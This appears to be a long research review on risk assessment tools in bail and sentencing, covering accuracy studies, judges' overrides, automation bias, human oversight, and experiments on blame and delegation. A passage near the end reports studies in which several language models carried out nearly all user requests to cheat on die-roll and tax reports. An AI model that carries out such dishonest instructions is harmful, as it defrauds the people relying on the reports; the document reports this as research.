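Feedback mattered far more when participants had to predict arrests for violent crime, which happened to only 11 per cent of the defendants. Participants were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it, although the instructions repeatedly stated how rare such arrests were. They did badly because they predicted too many arrests. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, but anyone who predicted that nobody would be arrested would have matched that score. The 29-point gap between COMPAS and participants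 without feedback therefore doesn't show that COMPAS could pick out the defendants who would be arrested.

A ranking test is more informative. In one set of cases, involving people on probation, 9 per cent later returned to custody. Some participants read ten additional facts about each person, including their drinking and employment. Suppose a probation office could closely supervise only half of these people. The half that participants thought riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who returned to custody, compared with about 50 per cent for a random half. The half with the highest scores on the LSI-R, a widely used risk assessment tool, contained 74 per cent, and the half ranked riskiest by Lin and colleagues' own statistical model contained 80 per cent. In another set of cases, where 29 per cent were rearrested, the gap was smaller, with 57 per cent for participants, 62 for the LSI-R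 and 66 for the model.

When both had only a few facts, the participants ranked defendants about as well as the model. Additional facts improved the model's ranking but hardly changed the participants'. This suggests that people can judge the main risk factors well enough but have trouble combining many of them, which is close to what Meehl thought.

None of the participants had to face a defendant. Judges do, and they also get police reports, lawyers' arguments and victims' statements, which contain useful information and distractions. Lin and colleagues expect this mix to make unaided judgement worse, and they mention several studies in which tools outperformed judges and correctional officers. Judges also rarely find out what happened to the people they released. Courts could record each judge's estimates and later tell her how many of her "high risk" defendants had reoffended. Lin and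 colleagues think this could correct a tendency to expect too much crime, but that it would be harder to improve how well a judge ranks defendants by risk.

### The defendants whom nobody releases

Researchers who compare a tool with real judges face the selective labels problem. They can see what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. In the bail data that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) uses, judges set bail for 31 per cent of defendants, and 45 per cent of those eventually got out. So about 17 of every 100 defendants stayed in jail, and researchers can't observe whether they would have missed a court date.

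Court records don't show how many jailed defendants would have missed court if they had been released. Suppose that 1,000 defendants have identical records, and that judges release 830 of them and jail 170. Of the 830, 166 miss court, or 20 per cent. If the jailed defendants would have behaved the same way, releasing everyone would have led to 34 more missed dates, or 200 in all. But perhaps the judges jailed many of the 170 because those defendants had said at the hearing that they would not come back. If 60 per cent of the 170 would have stayed away, there would have been 102 more missed dates, or 268 in all.

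Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated how a sentencing tool in Virginia would perform if judges always followed it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they had to make an optimistic assumption, that detained offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score. The simulation produced shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. If the judges had good reasons for detaining people that the score didn't capture, the real increase in reoffending would be larger.

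A judge may also care about more than the outcome the tool predicts. If she releases a man because his children need him at home, even though he will probably miss court, she has not necessarily made a bad forecast. Researchers can easily mistake such a preference for an error.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to deal with both problems. They used records of bail hearings in New York City from 2008 to 2013, where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. This makes it less likely that judges were pursuing other aims. Their program built decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It used facts available at the hearing, such as the charge and the criminal record, but not race, ethnicity or gender.

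To get around the missing outcomes, the researchers used the fact that chance largely determined which judge heard a case, and that some judges were more lenient than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, 20 of whom miss court, and a strict judge releases 70, 14 of whom miss court. Since the two judges see similar defendants, the program can start from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are already known, and jail the 20 it ranks as riskiest. If 9 of those 20 had missed court, then 11 of the remaining 70 did. The program and the strict judge have each jailed 30 of every 100 defendants, but 11 of those the program released missed court, compared with 14 of those the judge released.

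This method can't show what would happen if the program released people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For these defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues tested different assumptions about what the judges might have seen. In one simulation, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, but "crime" in the main results mostly means failing to appear in court. Missing a hearing is usually much less harmful than committing an assault, so preventing a missed hearing justifies less detention.

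According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk defendants with a minor charge and treated low-risk defendants with a serious charge as dangerous. When stricter judges jailed more people, they took the additional defendants from across the whole range of risk instead of choosing the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would have released. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it learned how they usually weighed the facts and left out whatever made them depart from this in individual cases.

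These results make the imaginary county's one-third reduction in needless detentions, from 900 to 600, look possible, but they don't show that any real county could achieve it. The simulation assumes that courts would always follow the program, but real judges who receive scores often depart from them. It also assumes that defendants would behave as before if the court changed whom it released. Courts also don't use this program. When Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a tool that courts do use, the Public Safety Assessment, with judges working alone, the tool misclassified more defendants and more often recommended cash bail for people who would not have reoffended. Anyone defending a particular county's tool therefore needs evidence about that tool.

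A tool can be about equally accurate for two racial groups overall but make different kinds of error for each. *Beyond The Algorithm* (Center for Court Innovation, 2019) summarises the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County. COMPAS made errors about equally often for black and white defendants, but among people who were not rearrested, it had labelled black defendants high risk more often. This can happen even if people labelled high risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and that 60 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffend in each. If the tool labels 50 people in the first group high risk, 20 of them are among its 50 non-reoffenders, a rate of 40 per cent. If it labels 20 people in the second group high risk, 8 of them are among its 80 non-reoffenders, a rate of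 10 per cent. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or some other unusual condition holds, no tool can equalise both the reoffending rate among people labelled high risk and the rate of each kind of error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of 11 studies in which bail tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. They add that the review's findings might have been different if the studies had compared error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues' program could reduce racial disparities along with crime or jailing, so greater accuracy doesn't have to make those disparities worse.

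### Which judges make mistakes

An average over all the judges in a city doesn't show how many of them predict badly. A UChicago Crime Lab (2024) report on New York City uses the term "systematic prediction mistake" for decisions that result from misjudging how likely a group of defendants is to miss court, given their recorded characteristics. The term excludes decisions that result from a judge's own view of who should have bail set.

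It is hard to tell whether a judge has mispredicted risk or simply has different preferences, because nobody can observe what she wants. But if she cares only about missed court dates and needless detention, some patterns of decisions make no sense however she weighs one against the other. Suppose she releases a group of defendants and half of them miss court, but she jails another group in which at most a quarter would have done so. No threshold for detention could justify both choices, so she must be wrong about at least one group's risk.

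Ashesh Rambachan (2024) applied reasoning of this kind to the New York data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. The true share could be higher, because the test would miss judges whose errors look like unusual preferences. He also found that results improved when a statistical rule replaced judges' decisions where they made such mistakes. Whether replacing all their decisions improved results depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct. This favours using a machine selectively, but a court would first need to find out where its judges make these mistakes.

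Judges often decide by simpler rules than they claim. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly finds that a few simple conditions describe much of what judges in Harris County, Texas, do, although different judges follow different rules. Depending on the judge, between 2 and 33 per cent of cases did not fit. The researchers read the files for a sample of these cases and found an explanation other than tiredness or whim every time. Some of the data contained errors, some defendants faced charges outside the county, and in other cases the judge had mentioned details missing from the data.

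This is some of the best evidence for keeping a judge involved, because a tool given only the data would have missed those details or relied on the errors. But the evidence doesn't show that the judges used the extra information well.

### Sentences without an answer key

No later event shows whether a criminal sentence was correct, so if a judge gives a burglar eight months and a program would have given him six, a study can't simply score the two for accuracy. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, considers three ways to compare sentencing programs and finds problems with each. His arguments apply equally to comparing a program with a judge.

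Closeness to human judges' sentences is a flawed measure of a sentencing program, because it penalizes the program for avoiding the judges' mistakes. Suppose a judge gave a burglar eight months partly because of a racial bias, and an unbiased judge would have given him six. A program that gave six months would score worse than one that gave eight. Similarly, people who buy software to read medical scans don't want it to reproduce radiologists' mistakes. Judges also disagree with one another, so it is unclear whose sentences the program should match.

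A better standard would be the sentence an offender should get under the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg accepts this standard in principle but thinks nobody can apply it yet. Theorists disagree, which is why Thomsen proposed averaging their answers. The main theories also rarely give an exact sentence length. People who think offenders should get what they deserve generally agree that a worse crime should get a longer sentence, but that principle doesn't determine whether a burglary deserves six months or eight. To choose between the two, people who judge punishment by its effects would need to know what the extra two months achieve, and the evidence is seldom that precise.

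Many theorists agree that courts punish too harshly. Andreas von Hirsch, for example, has argued that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes. One might therefore prefer the more lenient program, as long as both programs are too harsh. Without that condition, the rule would favour a program that gave murderers one day in prison. Even when both are too harsh, they may be lenient about different people. In an example of Ryberg's, one program gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, and another gives them 4, 3 and 9 months. If all six sentences are too long, the second program is better in that it imposes 16 months in total instead of 17, but it treats two of the three offenders worse. Ryberg knows of no theory that determines which program is better.

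His conclusion still allows some useful comparisons. Suppose two judges would give the same burglar one year and five years. Whatever the right sentence is, they miss it by at least two years on average. A program that always gave three years would never miss by more than the judges' average, and would often miss by less. If the right sentence were two years, the judges would be off by one year and three years, and the program by one. So making sentences more uniform can bring them closer to the right sentence even if nobody knows what that is. But this works only if the judges are looking at the same facts and the program's sentence is in the middle of their range. A program that gave every burglar five years would be just as consistent, but it could miss by more than the judges do on average.

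### Language models as judges

Tests of large language models on judicial decisions have the same difficulty. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran asked GPT-4o to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, repeating an experiment that other researchers had carried out with American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and hardly at all on sympathy, whereas the opposite was true of the judges. Prompts that encouraged the model to behave more like a human judge did not change this.

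GPT-4o did badly on the experiment's measure of agreement with judges. The experiment also tested whether the model would treat two defendants consistently when the law gave no reason to distinguish them, and it did well. Neither result shows that its decisions were more accurate than the judges'. Someone who thinks precedent should settle appeals will prefer the model, while someone who thinks judges rightly respond to features of a case that the rules leave out will not. OpenAI has since released much more capable models, so the results may not describe current systems.

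*AR-BENCH* (2026) is a set of tests in which models must detect, classify and correct errors that were deliberately added to court judgments. An altered judgment might convict the defendant of a similar but wrong offence, leave out one of his offences, impose a prison term outside the legal limits, or ignore a factor that should have affected the term. The original judgment serves as the standard for correct answers.

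Agreement with the original court is a reasonable measure of accuracy when the error is a term outside the legal limits, because the statute settles which terms are lawful. It is less convincing when the error is a neglected factor. If the court reduced a burglar's sentence from twelve months to ten because of his remorse, ten counts as correct on the benchmark. A model that made a good case for six would be marked wrong, even if the burglar deserved six months.

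## Court studies in which a judge keeps the last word

A risk score can improve a court's decisions only if the judge follows it in the right cases. Several studies have examined how recommendations affect real decisions, and a few have examined why judges follow the advice when they do.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the state's incarcerated population, Kentucky's legislature passed House Bill 463, which required judges to consider a defendant's risk score and recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Megan Stevenson, in "Assessing Risk Assessment in Action" (2018), found that judges changed how they set bail but that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Kentucky did not see the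 benefit expected of better forecasts, which is that courts can release more people without more crime.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In "Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans" they found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they saw no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were often lenient to young offenders whom the tool rated as high risk, perhaps because they thought young people less to blame. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a less defensible pattern, in which judges in Virginia tended to depart from the advice towards longer sentences when the offender was black.

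A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) compares the two states. Both tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but incarceration rates hardly changed, and judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the advice. Results elsewhere look slightly better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

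### A randomised trial in Dane County

Other things usually change when a state adopts a tool, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers run an experiment instead. The judge at a first hearing had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. In about half of the cases, selected at random, she received the Public Safety Assessment's scores and a recommendation. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published a first analysis in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a new method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

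Randomisation lets researchers compare mistakes made with and without the tool, even though they don't know what every defendant would have done. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom the same unknown number, N, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Without the tool, the judge gives 750 defendants signature bonds, and 600 of them stay out of trouble while 150 don't. With the tool, she again gives 750 signature bonds, but 620 of those defendants stay out of trouble and 130 don't. Cases of needless cash bail fall from N − 600 to N − 620 and bad releases fall from 150 to 130, so the tool prevents 40 mistakes, whatever N is.

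In the real trial, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of the 943 cases where she couldn't see it, and in 75.5 per cent of the 948 where she could. So she paid some attention to it. But she imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and her rate of mistakes did not detectably improve.

No defendant in the trial received an automated decision, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for how well the tool would have done by itself. The limits were still narrow enough to show that the tool would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

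A strict threshold may explain much of the tool's poor result. In cases that the judge decided without seeing its advice, the tool recommended cash bail 36 per cent of the time, and she imposed it 25 per cent of the time. The formula that turned scores into recommendations included the county's tolerance for risk, and a more lenient formula using the same scores might have made fewer mistakes. When the judge departed from the advice, she was usually more lenient, which spared some defendants the cash bail that the formula recommended.

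### How good the overrides are

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to remove the effect of the threshold. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020, and compared each judge with the city's tool at her own release rate. Suppose that a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest. If only 13 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, her overrides have added three cases of misconduct. A taste for leniency can't explain the difference, because she and the tool release the same number of people. (To estimate what jailed defendants would have done, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of judges to cases.)

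The judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations. They rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had picked defendants at random. The other 10 per cent beat the tool. The estimates are too imprecise to identify which judges these are, so a court could not use them to reserve discretion for its six or so best judges.

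The better judges used recorded facts such as age and criminal history much as the others did. Their advantage seems to have come from information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they said that mental health, drug problems and money mattered most of this information, while the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. They were more likely than the better judges to have worked in law enforcement.

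The two studies asked different questions about different tools, so their results need not conflict, even though this one looks like the opposite of the result in Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county had set them, including how harsh they were. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges could rank defendants by risk better than the tool did, regardless of the threshold. A county whose tool ranks people well but detains too many of them might keep the ranking and change the threshold, leaving its judges less to correct.

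The mid-Atlantic hearings were also a poor setting for individual judgement. Judges generally decided from a written report before the defendant had a chance to explain, for example, a missed court date. The defendant then appeared by video from jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him nothing.

### Whether following advice shields the judge

None of this explains why a judge follows a recommendation. She may learn something from it. She may also expect that being able to say she followed it will spare her some trouble if a defendant she releases goes on to rob someone. Albright (2025) uses the Kentucky law to separate these explanations in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

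Most courts adopt a prediction and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. Kentucky introduced them separately. It has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. By early 2011 an officer added up points for answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had missed court before. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge and described the case, often including the risk level, and the judge set bail within minutes. House Bill 463 kept the same scoring but added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants received no recommendation. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give a reason, and "flight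 risk" was enough.

If a recommendation only informs, the law should have changed little, since judges could already hear the risk level. Albright's alternative is a model in which judges care about their reputations. People will blame a judge who releases a man without money bail if he then offends. If she jails him, nobody can tell whether she was wrong. Let p be the chance that he offends after release and B the blame she would then face. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps him in jail and J whatever criticism she faces for jailing him. She demands money if p × B is greater than q × J, or in other words if

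p > qJ / B.

With invented values of q = 0.5, J = 1 and B = 4, the judge demands money from anyone whose risk is above 12.5 per cent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, so that B = 2, her threshold rises to 25 per cent. A defendant with a 20 per cent risk now goes home, although neither her forecast nor her view of what jail would do to him has changed.

Albright had records of about 131,000 cases. Before the law, 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. Afterwards the figure rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, or by about half. Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, which separates moderate from high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap had already been 6.5 percentage points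 before the law, because the words "moderate" and "high" influenced judges and people just above the line more often had a felony conviction. That leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of roughly 40 per cent over the 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail.

The law also required judges to hear the risk level, which some had perhaps ignored until then. To allow for this, Albright compared the two sides of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same and only the label differs. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9/9.9). After this correction, the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. The law also affected people accused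 of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a tool to see that these people are low risk, but the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 points from 66 per cent.

(The larger figures don't contradict Stevenson's finding that releases barely rose. Many people pay money bail and go home, so a judge can stop demanding it without emptying many cells.)

These results are strong evidence that a recommendation does more than pass on a prediction, but weaker evidence that it works by shielding judges from blame, which Albright did not measure. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature had the authority to decide how much risk the state should accept, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. They were also told only that the risk was "moderate", never a probability, so they may have inferred from the law that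 moderate risk was less dangerous than they had supposed. This last explanation doesn't work well for first offenders accused of misdemeanours, but the others do. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess treat the matter more generally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, where a recommendation acts as a default that decision-makers are reluctant to depart from, whatever the reason.

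Albright gives some anecdotes about blame. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man whose low bail didn't fit his risk assessment went on to kill. Albright has described the mechanism in different ways, perhaps because the evidence for it is indirect. A draft from March 2024 put the effect at 50 per cent and used the term "reputational cover". The 2025 version refers to reduced "liability", meaning blame rather than a legal duty to pay. An undated abstract mentions only "the cost of certain decisions".

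Elections offer a more direct test, since judges have more to fear from blame just before a vote. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that shortly before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterward. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often doesn't seem to have made their decisions much better. This fits the idea that judges use advice to protect themselves from blame, though they might have become tougher before an election even without the tool.

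Even if Albright is right about blame, the tool doesn't necessarily make the judge less responsible. In the model, it changes how much blame she expects, which can differ from how much she deserves. She still chose to release the defendant, and a victim can still fittingly ask her why. The blame she feared before Kentucky's law was also lopsided, because the public sees when a released defendant offends but can't see which jailed defendants would have behaved. A judge who jails people to avoid public blame gives their freedom less weight than she thinks it deserves, so Kentucky's recommendation may have let some judges act on their own values for the first time.

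It also moved part of the responsibility to the people who had set the threshold. About 90 per cent of defendants scored below 14 points, though judges had been sparing only 32 per cent from money bail. A threshold of 4 points would have matched existing practice. Legislators chose the more lenient threshold openly and could answer for it at an election. In this they resemble the chief judge who sets a policy for her whole county. A tool with a harsh threshold could likewise protect judges from blame for detaining defendants.

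### Automation bias

A judge who follows a tool to avoid blame may know that it is wrong. Automation bias is different because it comes from not checking. A judge would show it if she relied on a score of 0.7 to jail the man who missed court because of the flood, even though the file in front of her mentioned the flood, or if she missed an obvious danger because the tool hadn't flagged it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the court studies. Judges override their tools often, and in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time. This is good evidence that judges don't simply do what the machine recommends, but it doesn't show that they check its work. Suppose a judge rejects 18 of every 100 recommendations on impulse and signs the other 82 without reading the file. Her override rate matches the average that Angelova and colleagues found, but automation bias affects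 most of her decisions.

A better test would compare how judges treat correct and mistaken advice. Albright cites a study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl that comes close. Some sentences recommended by official guidelines contained calculation mistakes, which still influenced the sentences that judges gave. Sentencing guidelines are simpler than most risk tools, so errors in a tool would presumably be harder to notice.

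The same gap in the evidence limits what we can learn from these studies about responsibility. They record scores, orders, overrides and what released defendants did next. A judge who reads the file, questions the score and adopts it as her own conclusion may leave the same record as one who signs the order without thinking. Kentucky's data don't even include what the officer and the judge discussed on the phone. To find out whether judges could justify their decisions, researchers would have to ask them, or the defendants who tried to get an answer.

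### Two objections to keeping a person in charge

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He says the policies therefore do harm, because they make a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and let its vendor and the agency shift responsibility to the official who made the final decision. Albright mentions a similar response in health care. When researchers found racial bias in an algorithm, the company behind it replied that the algorithm's recommendation was only one of many pieces of information that doctors used.

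The court studies support part of Green's case. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges made decisions worse when they overrode the tool, so the right to override was a poor safeguard there. In Dane County, the judge did better than the tool would have done alone, which means her departures corrected some of its mistakes. Green's pessimism about what people can do is therefore too general. His point about legitimacy still holds, since a county could cite the judge's final word to justify keeping a badly set formula that she has to correct case by case.

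In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Madeleine Elish compares an operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a technology fails, the nearest human being absorbs the blame, even though she had little power to prevent the failure, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame went to the operators, although a control-room light had misled them into believing that a stuck-open valve was closed.

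A judge with sixty files and four minutes for each could end up in the same position. If the flooded man's case reached the newspapers, the county could say that its software only advises and that she signed the order. This seems to conflict with Albright's idea that a recommendation protects the judge, but the two may apply to different cases. Advice protects a judge more when she follows it than when she departs from it, while Elish's worry is greatest where the advice is faulty and the judge had no real chance to find out. Experiments are needed to show whom onlookers would in fact blame.

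Defenders of oversight can reply that this evidence counts only against bad arrangements and that better ones are possible. A court could give judges more time, tell them how accurate the tool is and how their past overrides turned out, let them hear the defendant before deciding, and require a reason more specific than "flight risk". Some of the evidence is encouraging. Kentucky's experience shows that the form in which judges receive advice can change what they do, and the best tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city show that a person can improve on a good tool. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to concentrate on the facts that those judges find useful. Ben-Michael and colleagues have worked out rules for when a court should show its judges a recommendation. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial, in Utah, to look for ways to improve the Public Safety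 Assessment itself.

These are reasons to try better designs, but none of the court studies described here tested whether more time, training or feedback improved judges' overrides. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before adopting a tool. Dane County's trial shows that a court can collect such evidence without letting a machine make any of the decisions. A county that applied Green's standard to the trial's result would have to change its formula or find a reason other than accuracy for using it.

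## Experiments and surveys on blame, delegation and acceptance

Court records show whether a judge followed a recommendation, but not whom people would have blamed for a bad outcome. Experimenters can find out by keeping the decision the same and changing who or what makes it. Most of their participants are students or online volunteers with a few dollars at stake, so the results are only a rough guide to how judges or defendants would behave.

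### Whether delegating changes how people act

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied what happens when one person leaves an unpleasant choice to another. They put Zurich students into groups of four to share 20 points, each worth about $2.40. One player, the decider, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave her and a second player 9 points each and the two receivers 1 point each. She could instead leave the choice to the second player. A randomly chosen receiver could then give up a point to take up to 7 points from the others.

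In the main version, with 144 participants, a decider who chose the unfair split herself lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If she delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, she lost only 1.31 on average and the second player lost 3.96. Deciders seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent of them delegated when the receivers could punish and only 17 per cent when they couldn't. After punishment, deciders who delegated earned the most, with an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one.

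In another version, the decider could delegate to a computerised die, which had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. She lost 4.64 points if she chose that split herself and 2.98 if the die did. So she could shift some blame to the die, but less than she could shift to a person.

With a human delegate, the two players lost a total of about 5 points for an unfair split whether or not the decider had delegated, so the blame moved from one to the other. With the die, their total loss fell from 4.99 points without delegation to 3.66 with it, so some of the blame disappeared. A die is a poor model of a risk assessment tool, though, because it predicts nothing and nobody could justify a bail decision by a die roll.

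Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating. They gave 597 people a standard test of honesty, in which a participant sees ten die rolls in private and earns more for reporting higher numbers, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and 95 per cent of them were honest. The others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

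- About 75 per cent were honest when they had to state which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- About 50 per cent were honest when they chose a set of example reports to train it.
- About 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second study had 801 participants, and those assigned to a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

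Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without spelling it out. This explains the differences between the three kinds of instruction well, but not why honesty fell by 20 percentage points even among people who had to write the rules. A person who tells a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one has spelled out the lie completely. The researchers had not expected that drop, and their questions about participants' moral emotions produced no clear pattern.

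A county faces a similar choice when it sets up a bail tool. If it uses a table of points, somebody has to write down that a missed hearing counts against a defendant. If it asks for software that minimises reoffending, the software may end up applying the same rule, or a harsher one, without any official stating it, so officials might tolerate treatment they would not have been willing to write down. But the participants in these studies were lying for money, while an official who gives a bail tool a goal may honestly fail to foresee what it will do.

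People can also instruct a machine in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote such instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. In a similar experiment on tax, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare slightly more, 85.0 per cent.

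Human and machine agents differed much more. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests, even though refusing cost them money. An explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than a general reminder about honesty did. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, the difference is a reason, separate from predictive accuracy, to have people carry out decisions. For example, a clerk might refuse if a county official quietly asked them to raise the risk scores of people from one neighbourhood.

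### Whom people hold responsible

Lima and colleagues asked about several kinds of responsibility separately in two surveys on bail. The 394 American respondents who passed the attention checks each read about eight real defendants from Broward County. A human judge was assigned to four of the cases and an AI program to the other four. In one survey their role was to advise the judge, and in the other it was to make the decision. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "The AI program has the skills needed to prevent further offenses" on a scale from −3 to 3. The table gives the estimated rating for human beings minus that for AI programs, so a positive figure means that respondents assigned more of that kind of responsibility to the human being. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

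| Kind of responsibility | As decision-maker | As adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Has the authority | 0.89* | 0.75* |
| Has the skills | 0.80* | 0.65* |
| Has the task | 0.28* | 0.33* |
| Ought to see that it is done | 0.21* | 0.28* |
| Should justify the decision or advice | −0.02 | 0.17* |
| Caused the outcome | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Deserves blame | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Should pay compensation | −0.05 | 0.12 |
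| Deserves praise | 0.46* | 0.13 |

Respondents thought a human judge was more clearly in charge and better qualified, but they blamed her no more than they blamed the program. They gave blame and liability the lowest ratings for both humans and AI programs, and gave the demand for a justification the highest. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may have rated liability low because they expected the court or the government to pay. The respondents were younger and more liberal than Americans in general.

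Blame depended much more on what the decision was than on who made it. Decision-makers who denied bail received blame ratings about 1.1 points lower than those who granted it. Albright assumes such an imbalance in explaining why real judges follow recommendations.

In the advice survey, respondents rated the adviser but not the judge who followed the advice, so the survey can't show whether blaming a program reduces the blame on the judge. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) came closer to testing this, with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether her own answers or a delegate's would count. Depending on the group, the delegate was another participant or an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants. The experimenters then picked one answer at random, and a third person earned extra money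 if it was right. That person could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to 4 euros.

People on average gave a reward even after a wrong answer, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. In the group with human delegates, participants who failed by themselves received €0.73, and those whose delegate failed received €0.83. In the group with the algorithm, participants who failed by themselves received €0.85, and those whose algorithm failed received €1.30. Only the difference in the algorithm group was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

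The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Delegating to the machine improved the reward by 44 cents and delegating to a person improved it by 10, but Feier and colleagues report no test of whether the 34-cent difference could be chance. When the answer was right, participants who delegated to the machine also received 32 cents more than those who relied on themselves. That difference was not significant, but people may have approved of using the algorithm whatever the outcome. If delegating to the machine did bring an advantage, participants didn't exploit it. In the machine group 56 per cent delegated, compared with 46 per cent in the group that could delegate to a person, a difference that could easily be chance.

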